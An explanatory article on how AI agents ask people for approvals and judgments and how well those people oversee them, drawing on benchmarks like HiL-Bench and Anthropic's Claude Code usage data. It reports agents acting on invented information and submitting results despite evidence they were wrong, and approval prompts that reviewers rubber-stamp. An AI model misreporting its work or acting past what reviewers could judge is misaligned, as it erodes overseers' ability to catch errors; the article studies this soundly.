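# How well people judge when AI agents call on them for narrow decisions

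## How an AI agent asks a person for a judgment

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using a language model to decide on each step and software tools to take it. Agents search the web, edit files, fill in forms, send messages and buy things. An agent cannot or should not take some steps alone. It can then send a person a short request, wait for the reply and use it to continue its own work. Such a request is a human call. The person may have to approve a command, pick one of two flights, say whether a scan shows a fracture, or walk to a bridge and look at the water.

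Developers use some of these calls as a safeguard. The agent stops before a risky action, and a person decides whether it should go ahead. Whether this works depends on how well people judge a narrow question that comes partway through work they have not been following, from the same system whose work they are judging.

### One call from start to finish

Agents interact with the outside world through tool calls. The language model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

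An agent can call on a person through the same mechanism it uses to call tools. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists a person among the agent's tools. It keeps a profile of the person's capabilities (judgment, creativity, the ability to act in the physical world), information (expertise, private facts, preferences) and authority (what the person may decide, and what the agent may not do without asking). The model repeatedly splits the task into smaller parts and decides whether it or the person should do each one. When it chooses the person, it writes a message, reads the reply and updates its record of the task.

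In a hypothetical case, a user tells a coding agent to free up space on a company server. The agent finds 14 large backup files that nobody has opened for a year, and it can't tell from its instructions whether anyone still needs them. The model writes the question "Delete 14 unused backup files?" with Yes and No buttons and sends it to the user, although the database administrator would have been a better judge. The user is in a meeting and presses Yes. The model receives the answer as another line of text, and the agent deletes the files and moves on to the next folder.

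The user contributed only the word "yes", and most of what shaped that answer happened earlier. The agent had inferred "unused" from a date and had chosen to ask the user rather than the administrator. The answer also needs interpreting, because "yes" might cover only these 14 files or old backups in general.

Tang and colleagues point out that people are also unusual tools because their response times vary, they can refuse or negotiate, and their attention runs out. A person's answer may depend on how the agent phrases the request, unlike the output of a program that measures file sizes.

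### What agents ask for, and whom they ask

Human calls fall into roughly five kinds, according to what the agent lacks.

| Kind of request | Example | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | May the agent delete these 14 files? | The right to allow or refuse |
| Choice between options | The cheap flight with a stop, or the direct one? | A decision on a trade-off |
| Missing information or preference | What is the budget for the trip? | Facts the agent has no access to |
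| Expert judgment or label | Does this scan show a fracture? | Trained skill |
| Observation in the physical world | How high is the water under the bridge? | Eyes and ears in the right place |

An approval prompt is a request for permission to take one specific action. In practice, requests for permission overlap with requests for expert judgment. The Cambridge computer scientist Umang Bhatt gives the example of a hiring agent that ranks job candidates and then asks a manager to approve the top one (Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*). The manager sees a request for permission, but answering it properly would require assessing the candidates, which is expert work and takes much longer than a click.

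The person an agent asks is usually its user, an employee or a paid stranger. The user set the task, knows what it is for and lives with the result. An employee knows the workplace but may never have seen the task. In one of Bhatt's examples, a scheduling agent asks a senior nurse whether a certain consultant can take on another complex case this week. A paid stranger knows little beyond what the request says. A user who wants the job finished, however, probably has more reason than a stranger to approve a doubtful step.

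Some people fit none of these groups. Bhatt mentions an agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and the people who answered became part of its task without agreeing to it.

### People inside programs before agents

Programs were sending questions to people long before they could write the questions themselves. Researchers called this human computation, a term that got its modern sense from Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis. Quinn and Bederson's *Human Computation* (2011) surveyed the field and drew two conditions from competing definitions. The problem has to be of a kind that computers might one day solve, and the computational system has to direct what the people do. The second condition excludes Wikipedia, whose authors choose which articles to write.

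Much of this work ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small jobs and the standard example of crowdwork. In crowdwork, a requester splits paid online work into small tasks for many people, who usually know neither the requester nor each other. Developers could write programs that posted tasks automatically. About 90% of the tasks paid ten cents or less, according to figures that Quinn and Bederson cite.

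Several systems in the survey already worked somewhat like an agent calling on a person. In reCAPTCHA, software transcribed scanned pages of old books, and when it could not read a word with confidence, it showed the word to someone logging in to an unrelated website. The person typed what they saw, and the transcription continued. The software selected which words to send, but the engineers had fixed the request in advance, so people were always asked to type the word in the picture.

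In *VizWiz* (2010), Bigham, Jayant and colleagues built a phone application that let a blind person photograph something, speak a question about it and hear answers from workers on Mechanical Turk. The software began recruiting workers while the user was still taking the picture. Over a week, 11 blind users asked 82 questions, such as what a can contained or what temperature an oven was set to. The first answer was correct in 71 cases (86.6%) and arrived after 133 seconds on average. Each question received an average of 3.3 answers, which together cost about seven cents per question.

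That is a good result for strangers working at that price, but part of the success came from letting workers reply that a picture was too blurry. Bigham and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it accurately explained why the photograph was unusable, and only 55 of the 82 photographs were good enough for a proper answer. The users also got several opinions. For the oven, one worker answered 425 degrees but warned that the image was hard to see, and two others answered 400 and 450. In all 82 cases, a correct answer had arrived by the third reply.

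In VizWiz, the person who needed the answer also wrote the question. One user wanted to know the color of a "neck pillow". The photograph showed two pillows, and the worker could tell from the word "neck" which one to look at. The user could include that word because they knew what the question was for.

An agent now handles all of these parts. It detects the gap, words the question, often chooses the person and interprets the reply. Tang and colleagues draw a similar contrast with earlier systems, which treated people as services that a program could call, but typically within a fixed task structure. The nearest precedent in Quinn and Bederson's survey is probably FACTory, a game in which players confirmed or corrected statements that the Cyc system had inferred from text. But people had designed the game's format, and every player faced the same kind of question.

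A programmer who writes one question for ten thousand workers can try it out, read the strange answers and reword it, but an agent's question may go out once, to one person, untested. The usual quality controls of crowdwork are also harder to apply. Quinn and Bederson list redundancy, in which several people do the same task and a vote decides, and seeding, in which the requester mixes in questions with known answers to find careless workers. An approval prompt in the middle of a job normally comes with neither the extra people nor the stock of solved cases that these methods need. Errors can also start with the agent, unlike a misread reCAPTCHA word, which was the worker's own mistake. If an agent has misunderstood its task, its question can contain the misunderstanding, and a careful answer will not remove it.

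### RentAHuman and the extent of the practice

The best-known attempt to let agents call on people as a paid service is RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. Agents can connect to it through MCP or another programming interface. According to RentAHuman, the requester first states the task, the place and the proof required, then chooses a person or lets an agent choose. The requester then reviews the proof and releases the payment, which the site has held until then.

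Within two weeks of its launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers, and its home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. A profile shows only that someone signed up, and the home page doesn't list the number of finished jobs.

The listings suggest a much smaller business. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings that were public on February 20, 2026. Of these, 168 were open and 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those 37 had no places filled, so "completed" may often mean only that the requester closed the listing. One listing can seek hundreds of workers, and the 303 together offered 12,049 places. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the listings were wholly or partly filled, which cannot be right if 168 were still open. Their own breakdown makes sense if 295 is the number of filled places, which would be about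 2.4% of the total. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, so a lack of willing workers was not what kept places empty. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

Little had changed by the end of May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that requesters had already cancelled 404 of them. Only 48.5% of the listings called for action in the physical world, though the site was meant for such tasks. Two rival marketplaces were almost empty. The study covers what requesters advertised, not what workers did, so it doesn't show how many jobs were finished either.

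It is also unclear how many of the requests come from agents. In YeckehZaare's sample, 676 listings were labeled as coming from a human, 72 from an agent or bot, and 31 from "other". Nobody can verify these labels from the public data, and there is some reason to distrust them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings had been posted through a programming interface, and all 99 were labeled "human". But people can post through a programming interface too, so those labels may be correct. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País that most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

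*Hire a human*, an El País report (Pérez Colomé, 2026), calls the platform's success symbolic for now, and its opening example supports this. Someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them, but the idea and the money came from an artist who wanted to try the site.

Larger companies are moving in the same direction. Upwork, the freelance marketplace, has put its service inside leading AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026). For now, though, agents rarely hire strangers on their own initiative, so most of the evidence on how strangers judge has to come from older crowdwork. An agent that needs a person's judgment usually asks its user, inside its own window. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, routinely ask their users to approve commands.

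### Supplying information and checking the agent

Bhatt compares two clinicians who work with an agent. One exercises authority by signing off on a treatment plan. The other gets a message to check whether the patient has a fever, and briefly serves as a thermometer. Both answer a request and may help the patient, but only the first can stop the agent from doing something wrong.

Oversight in this sense requires that the person judge something the agent has done or is about to do, and that the person's answer can change it. Calls in which the person only supplies information are not oversight, though they can make an agent far more useful, and a study may well find that the agent does better work with them.

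The same kind of request can ask a person to supply information or to check the agent's work. A radiologist who labels a scan for an agent supplies information, while one who reviews the agent's own label checks it. Someone who photographs a water level supplies information, unless the purpose is to check whether a gate that the agent reported as closed really is closed. Choices between options are harder to classify. A traveler asked to pick flight A or flight B can improve the trip, but can't object that both go to the wrong city unless the request allows it.

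Bhatt argues that many approval prompts, though they look like a clear case of a check, exist to move liability from the developer to the person who clicks. The essay's example is OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could shop online but handed control back to the user for the payment. The example doesn't fully support the accusation, because the essay offers no evidence about the developers' motives and a handover at checkout also protects the user from an unwanted purchase. But part of the argument holds whatever the motive, since a confirmation makes the person answerable for the outcome even if they weren't in a position to judge it. Whether the confirmation was oversight depends on whether the person would have refused a bad request.

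In human computation, as Quinn and Bederson define it, the system directs the person, which is harmless for a task like reading smudged words. An approval prompt is meant to let the person direct the system, but it creates a conflict that human computation never faced, because the agent decides when to ask, what to ask about and how to word the request.

### Measuring how well people check

Two numbers describe a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer stops. Neither is much use without the other, because a reviewer who stops everything has a perfect catch rate and one who approves everything has no false alarms.

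Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 1,025 approval prompts, 25 for dangerous actions and 1,000 for safe ones. The figures below are invented and describe the same reviewer on three different days.

| | Dangerous items stopped | Acceptable items stopped | Share of prompts approved | Share of decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 20 of 25 (80%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Readier to say yes | 14 of 25 (56%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 97.7% | 98.0% |
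| Seeing less | 14 of 25 (56%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 93.8% | 94.0% |

The catch rate falls by the same amount on the second and third days, but for different reasons. On the second day, the reviewer can still tell dangerous from acceptable just as well but demands stronger grounds for refusing. On the third day, the reviewer's standard for refusing is unchanged, but the reviewer is worse at telling the two apart.

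Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates these two causes. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of danger, which one can treat as a number. The impressions from acceptable items scatter in a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Those from dangerous items scatter just as widely around a higher value, *d*′, the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer stops every item whose impression exceeds a response threshold, *t*. Writing *H* for the catch rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, one gets

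*t* = −*z*(*F*) and *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

For the attentive day this gives a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a threshold of 1.6. When the reviewer is readier to say yes, the threshold rises to 2.3 and sensitivity doesn't change. When the reviewer sees less, sensitivity drops to 1.8 and the threshold stays at 1.6. The exact values depend on the model, since real impressions may not follow bell curves of equal width, but having both rates can help show whether the reviewer saw less or was readier to say yes, which can't be determined from the number of bad actions caught alone.

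The measures in the last two columns are convenient but misleading. Approval rates are the easiest to read off a company's logs, but they barely distinguish the attentive reviewer (93.2%) from the one who sees less (93.8%). The share of correct decisions is even more misleading. Because dangerous prompts are rare, someone who approved all 1,025 prompts without reading them would be right 97.6% of the time, more often than the attentive reviewer.

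Computing a catch rate requires knowing which items were dangerous. Experimenters know because they plant bad actions among good ones, much as requesters on Mechanical Turk seeded their tasks with solved questions. In ordinary use, nobody has the correct answers. Bhatt proposes that agents log every request they make of a person, including the question and how the reply was used. Such a log would at least let auditors judge a sample afterward.

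Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It shows when people accept a wrong output that they would have rejected had they judged the item unaided. Agreement alone does not prove bias, because agreeing with a system that is usually right can be good judgment. Either of the two causes above can produce the bias. Bhatt imagines a content moderator with too many AI-flagged posts to review, who might approve them by default or stop reading them. Approving by default is a shift of the threshold, and no longer reading is a loss of sensitivity. A clearer display of the post could help a moderator who is missing problems, but would do little for one who sees them and approves anyway.

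## Which questions agents choose to put to people

An agent that never stopped to ask a person would sometimes do serious damage, but stopping at every doubtful step would make the work take longer than if a person did it alone. A developer or user can set a fixed rule for when the agent must ask, such as requiring approval for every command. Without such a rule, the model chooses when to ask, and people judge only the questions it puts to them.

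### When a question is worth its cost

The basic reasoning for deciding when to ask a person is older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step.) LookOut could do nothing, fill in the appointment itself, or ask first. The value of each option depended on whether the user wanted an appointment, so LookOut used its probability estimate to pick the option with the highest expected value.

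Some invented values, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1, show how this works.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, asking is worth 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*). Asking beats doing nothing when *p* is above 33%, and acting beats asking when *p* is above 78%, so the program should ask only between those values. If the user is absorbed in other work, so that an unneeded question is worth only 0.5 instead of 0.7, the range for asking narrows to between 45% and 71%.

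LookOut could assume that the user knew the answer, because people know whether they want an appointment. Someone checking an agent's work may not know whether a command is dangerous, so the comparison needs another term. Asking pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is now the chance that the agent is wrong, *r* the chance that the person corrects the error, *L* the loss this avoids, and *c* the cost of asking.

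Whether an agent should ask a person can depend on how well that person judges, even when the agent's uncertainty and the stakes stay the same. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $500, and asking costs $8 in time and delay. If the person corrects 60% of errors, asking is worth 0.10 × 0.60 × $500 = $30, so the agent should ask. If the person corrects only 14%, asking is worth $7, so the agent should not ask. The break-even point is 16%.

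This calculation leaves out false alarms. If the person who corrects 60% of errors also refuses 30% of good actions, and each wrong refusal costs $100, the refusals cost an average of $27 per question (0.90 × 0.30 × $100). That leaves $3 of the $30, which is less than the $8.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply Horvitz's kind of reasoning to agents built on language models. The agent lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and estimates how good its best action would be given those beliefs. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers, updates its beliefs after each one, and averages how good its best action would then be. The expected improvement is the question's value of information. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts without asking.

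In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. In one set of guessing tasks with the highest penalty, it finished at −0.96 points, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The model has to estimate all the probabilities itself, and Dong and colleagues found its estimates less reliable for medical diagnoses than for guessing animals. The researchers also apply the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

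An agent can often look for the answer instead of asking, and it may share its user with other agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that each lack one detail and depend on one person. Every failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is an even chance that the detail is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second has 17% if the first fails, and the third has 10% if both fail. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time to answer and for the delay to the task.

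An agent with plenty of other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. No ranking that scores each agent's question separately can always put the best one first, because answering any question keeps the other agents waiting. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' scheduling method cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

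But Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct. This keeps the mathematics manageable and is reasonable enough for a forgotten preference. For oversight, though, it removes the most important term. With *r* fixed at 100%, the question in the $500 example looks worth $50 whoever answers it, so the agent would keep paying $8 for answers worth $7. Dong and colleagues' formula can account for unreliable answers because it gives each possible answer a probability, but the agent would need to know how often its user is wrong.

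### Noticing that something is missing

This arithmetic doesn't help an agent that is confidently wrong. Such an agent estimates its chance of error as near zero, so it sees no reason to ask, even if the person would have judged well.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps in the information they are given, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* They started with 300 tasks of a kind that strong models could already solve, half of them repairs to real software and half database questions. Trained annotators then removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each task. One task asked about "quick pit stops" without defining how short a stop had to be. Another asked for statistics on schools in northern California but named schools in the south. These gaps, called blockers, had to be realistic, and the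 agent had to be unable to guess the missing detail or find it in the files. Tasks stayed in the benchmark only if models that could not ask questions solved no more than 5% of them.

The agents could ask a "human" for help through a tool, but a second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, took the person's place. It compared each question with a list of the blockers. If the question targeted one of them, the tool returned the correct detail. Otherwise, including when the question was too broad, the tool returned "irrelevant question".

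Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker, and recall, *R*, is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either one is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

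When given every detail, the four models in the study solved 75% to 89% of the tasks, averaged over the two domains and counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. They solved 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. In a later version of the paper, Elfeki and colleagues revised the results slightly and reported these figures separately for each domain.

| Model | Database, all details given | Database, may ask | Software, all details given | Software, may ask |
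|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Part of this collapse comes from the scoring, because a task counts as solved only if the agent clears up every blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks, which had about four each. If it noticed each one independently, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, close to the 39% it achieved. The success rates therefore understate how good the agents were at asking, though missing four blockers in ten is still a lot.

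The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task and mostly worked from wrong assumptions without detecting them. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too vague to get an answer. Claude sometimes submitted a result despite clear evidence that it was wrong, when it could have asked a question instead. This happened in 8 of the 20 database failures that Elfeki and colleagues attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information.

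These weaknesses have shrunk quickly. Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions that asked about a blocker and penalizing the rest. In *HiL-Bench* (2026), their summary of the work, they report that the model's Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training on one domain also improved its questions in the other.

Newer models have improved even more. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These appear to be success rates when the model is allowed to ask questions. They aren't strictly comparable with the paper's figures, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the page and 24% in the paper, but the page's top score is still about twice its score for Opus 4.6.

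Some of the gap remains. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the fully specified software tasks in one of the tests on Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, but only 57% of the tasks in HiL-Bench. The tasks and the software around the model differ, so one can't simply subtract one score from the other, but a lack of programming skill is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

In HiL-Bench, asking is almost always better than guessing. A guess is nearly certain to be wrong, the answer to a question is always right, and a needless question only reduces precision somewhat. This makes the benchmark a good test of whether agents notice what they don't know, but it can't show whether an agent weighs a person's time sensibly or what happens when the person answers badly.

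The timing of a question also matters. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task, with no access to the database, it asked about just 11% of the blockers. Most gaps became apparent only once work had begun, so an agent can't collect all its questions at the start. But waiting has drawbacks, which Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it automatically at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent would have asked.

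On tasks that involved using various software tools, learning a missing goal helped agents a lot at the beginning but soon made almost no difference. Agents succeeded in 78% of cases when they learned the goal 10% of the way through, in 50% when they learned it at 30%, and in 39% at 70%, compared with 40% when they never learned it. The benefit of learning a missing input, such as which data source to use, declined more slowly. On software tasks, agents that learned of a missing rule 90% of the way through succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for those that never did. This contradicts the statement in Gulati and colleagues' summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

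Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether and when to ask questions in 300 sessions, with a simulated user who always gave the right answer. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, around the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which is a strange label because every task was missing information, although the agent could complete some tasks without it. All three are older models, and the newer HiL-Bench scores suggest that current ones ask better questions. It is unclear whether they also ask earlier, because HiL-Bench doesn't score timing.

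### The Human Tool experiment

Tang and colleagues tested their Human Tool system with real people answering the agent. Of the 32 participants, 16 planned trips and 16 wrote story outlines. Each person did two comparable 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary chat assistant that had the same language model (GPT-4o) and tools. Half started with Human Tool and half with the chat assistant, so that practice would not favor either system. This within-subject design compares each person with themselves, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill.

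A script checked the finished travel plans against each task's requirements. In one task, two people wanted to go from Ithaca to Newark for three days on $1,200, without driving and with a whole apartment or house to themselves. Average accuracy was 72.7% with the chat assistant and 86.7% with Human Tool, a statistically significant difference even with only 16 participants (p = 0.003). Story outlines also improved, from 58.6 to 68.4 points on an automatic score, and 20 independent raters preferred the ones made with Human Tool. Participants reported less mental effort with Human Tool when writing stories, but the difference for travel wasn't statistically significant.

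This is decent evidence that an agent can lead a task, call on a person along the way and end up with a better result, but weaker evidence that the calls caused the improvement. Human Tool also divided the task into steps and guided people through them, while users of the chat assistant had to organize the work themselves. Participants credited this clear, step-by-step structure, although Tang and colleagues describe the ability to call on the person as the only difference between the conditions. A version with the same structure but no calls would have helped separate the effect of the calls from that of the structure.

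The system also asked questions that people were well placed to answer. Its instructions told it to begin by explaining the background and the goal, so people knew what their answers were for. It then asked mostly about preferences and choices, such as how to trade cost against comfort. People know best what they want, so *r* was probably close to 100% for many of these questions. *r* could be much lower for other questions, such as whether a database command is safe.

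Tang and colleagues planted no errors and did not measure how often participants caught mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a bad plan. A few interview remarks hint that they might not have. Some participants reported feeling "carried along" by the agent's strong guidance, which made the work easier but may also have made them less inclined to stop and object. Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to give users more control. The remarks are weak evidence, particularly because the participants were all between 21 and 35 and mostly used AI often.

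### Why Claude Code stops, and when its users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main source on how agents behave outside the laboratory. It draws on records of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns by why the agent had stopped. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so the resulting percentages depend on Claude's classification.

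Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to get diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get missing passwords or other access in 12%. Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

That 11% probably leaves out most of the approval prompts that users saw. By default, Claude Code requires approval for each action, whether or not the model has doubts. Unlike the model's own judgment, this rule also stops the agent when it is confidently wrong. But it produces many prompts, nearly all of them for harmless actions. If only 1% of actions are wrong instead of 10%, the reviewer who corrects 60% of errors in the $500 example is worth $3 per question, well below the $8 cost. The programmer Simon Willison also doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps leads to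 safe behavior. Users may refuse a whole plan more readily than a single command.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also tended to outnumber user interruptions by a wider margin at each level of complexity above the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. That seems right, but Claude could ask more often on hard tasks and still miss most of the errors in them. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

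Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude's actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each step in advance.

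The figures fit that account, but other explanations fit them too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed all along from those who quit early. And many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. According to the same classification, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions users stopped under either habit, so the study can't show which has the higher catch rate.

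Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, uses these results to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. It says such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether a person can step in when needed. This argument is fairly persuasive for coding agents, since users can test software and undo most changes. It is weaker for actions that take effect at once. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A user who has switched to automatic approval can stop such an email only if they notice it in time or the agent stops to ask.

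## What happens when a question arrives without its context

An agent that stops to ask a person something has to decide what to put in the request. By then it may have gone through hundreds of files and messages, but the person gets only a sentence or two.

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills asks an employee, "Approve $4,800 to this supplier?" and shows nothing else on the screen. The employee has no real basis for an answer, but will probably say yes because the supplier's name is familiar, the amount is ordinary and most such payments are fine.

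Now suppose the agent attaches an invoice for 40 chairs at $120 each. The employee remembers the chairs arriving last week, so they now have good reason to say yes.

Then the agent adds a note that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday after an emailed request. The right answer is now no, at least until someone has phoned the supplier on a number the company already had. In a common type of fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier so that the company pays a genuine debt into the criminal's account. The invoice made the employee more confident but gave no protection against this fraud, because the chairs and the price were real.

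### Four kinds of missing context

A request about a bill can leave out the agent's goal. If the agent is paying every overdue bill before the end of the quarter, the employee should check whether this one is overdue. If it is trying to keep the supplier from halting deliveries, the employee should answer quickly, because deliveries could stop while the request waits.

A question can also leave out what the agent has already tried. For example, the agent may be retrying a payment that the bank rejected this morning because the name and account number didn't match. An employee who sees only the second attempt may approve it without knowing about the mismatch.

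The employee also needs to know what depends on the answer. The agent may treat a yes as permission to make only this payment, or to pay all later invoices into the same account too. A mistaken transfer may be hard to get back, so it calls for a more careful check than a payment the company could cancel.

The hardest omissions to prevent are facts the requester did not think to include. The agent may have updated the bank details as a routine job, marked the job finished and never connected it with the payment. To mention the change, the agent would have to recognize that it mattered, and an agent that recognized this would probably not have proposed the payment.

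If a request looks the same whether or not the bank details have changed, even a careful employee can't tell the two situations apart. Suppose 1,000 payment requests that all look alike arrive in a year, 10 of them after a fraudulent change of bank details. An employee who refuses 5% of the good payments will, on average, refuse 5% of the fraudulent ones too. A more suspicious employee would refuse more of both, but the catch rate would still equal the false-alarm rate, so sensitivity, the *d*′ of signal detection theory, is zero.

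Now suppose the same employee, no more skilled or attentive than before, sees a note whenever bank details have changed recently. This happens for 30 of the 1,000 payments, and the employee phones the supplier each time. The calls stop all 10 frauds. The other 20 calls are unnecessary and affect about 2% of the good payments.

A request to approve "the second option" without a list of options is obviously incomplete, and the employee can ask for the list. But the payment request reads as a complete and sensible question, and only someone who already knew about the bank details could see that anything was missing.

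### The same items judged with and without context

Researchers can measure the effect of missing context by giving the same items to different people, some with the surrounding material and some without. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, did this with 40 conversations in which someone was looking for a movie to watch. Seventy-eight experienced Mechanical Turk workers judged one reply from each conversation. In one task, they decided whether the recommended movie was relevant to the user's request. In another, they also saw the user's next message and rated how useful the reply was on a three-point scale. Three people judged each reply in every condition.

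Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues think these workers had no evidence against the reply and made assumptions about what the user had asked for. Workers leaned toward a favorable answer especially often when the user's message referred to something they couldn't see, such as a request for a movie similar to the one originally wanted. They did so even though they could see that context was missing.

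Siro and colleagues also measured how far the workers agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two people agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Two people who agree on 80% of items when chance alone would produce 50% agreement have a kappa of 0.6. Some workers saw part or all of the earlier conversation, while others saw only a short aid, which was either the user's first stated request, copied from the conversation, or a text written by the language model GPT-4.

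| Added to the exchange being judged | Agreement on relevance (κ) | Agreement on usefulness (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first stated request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

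Workers who saw the whole conversation agreed with each other more on relevance but less on usefulness. Siro and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting evidence. For instance, a reply might recommend a movie the user had already mentioned, and the user might then promise to watch it. Workers who saw less of the conversation could not tell that the recommendation was a repeat, so they had less to disagree about.

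High agreement can mean that none of the raters has seen the context that complicates the question. In a study by Siro and colleagues, workers without context agreed fairly well with each other about usefulness, but their labels matched those given with the full conversation in only about 15% of cases. Labels picked at random from three options would match about a third of the time, so the context must have shifted many of the ratings. For relevance, where random labels would match half the time, the two sets matched in 61% of cases. It is less certain which labels were right, because the study had no ratings from the people who had wanted the movies.

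Context mattered much less often in an experiment on rude comments, though it could change how an individual comment read. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were "toxic", meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. "Great argument!" looks like praise until one reads the comment before it, which calls someone "inherently stupid".

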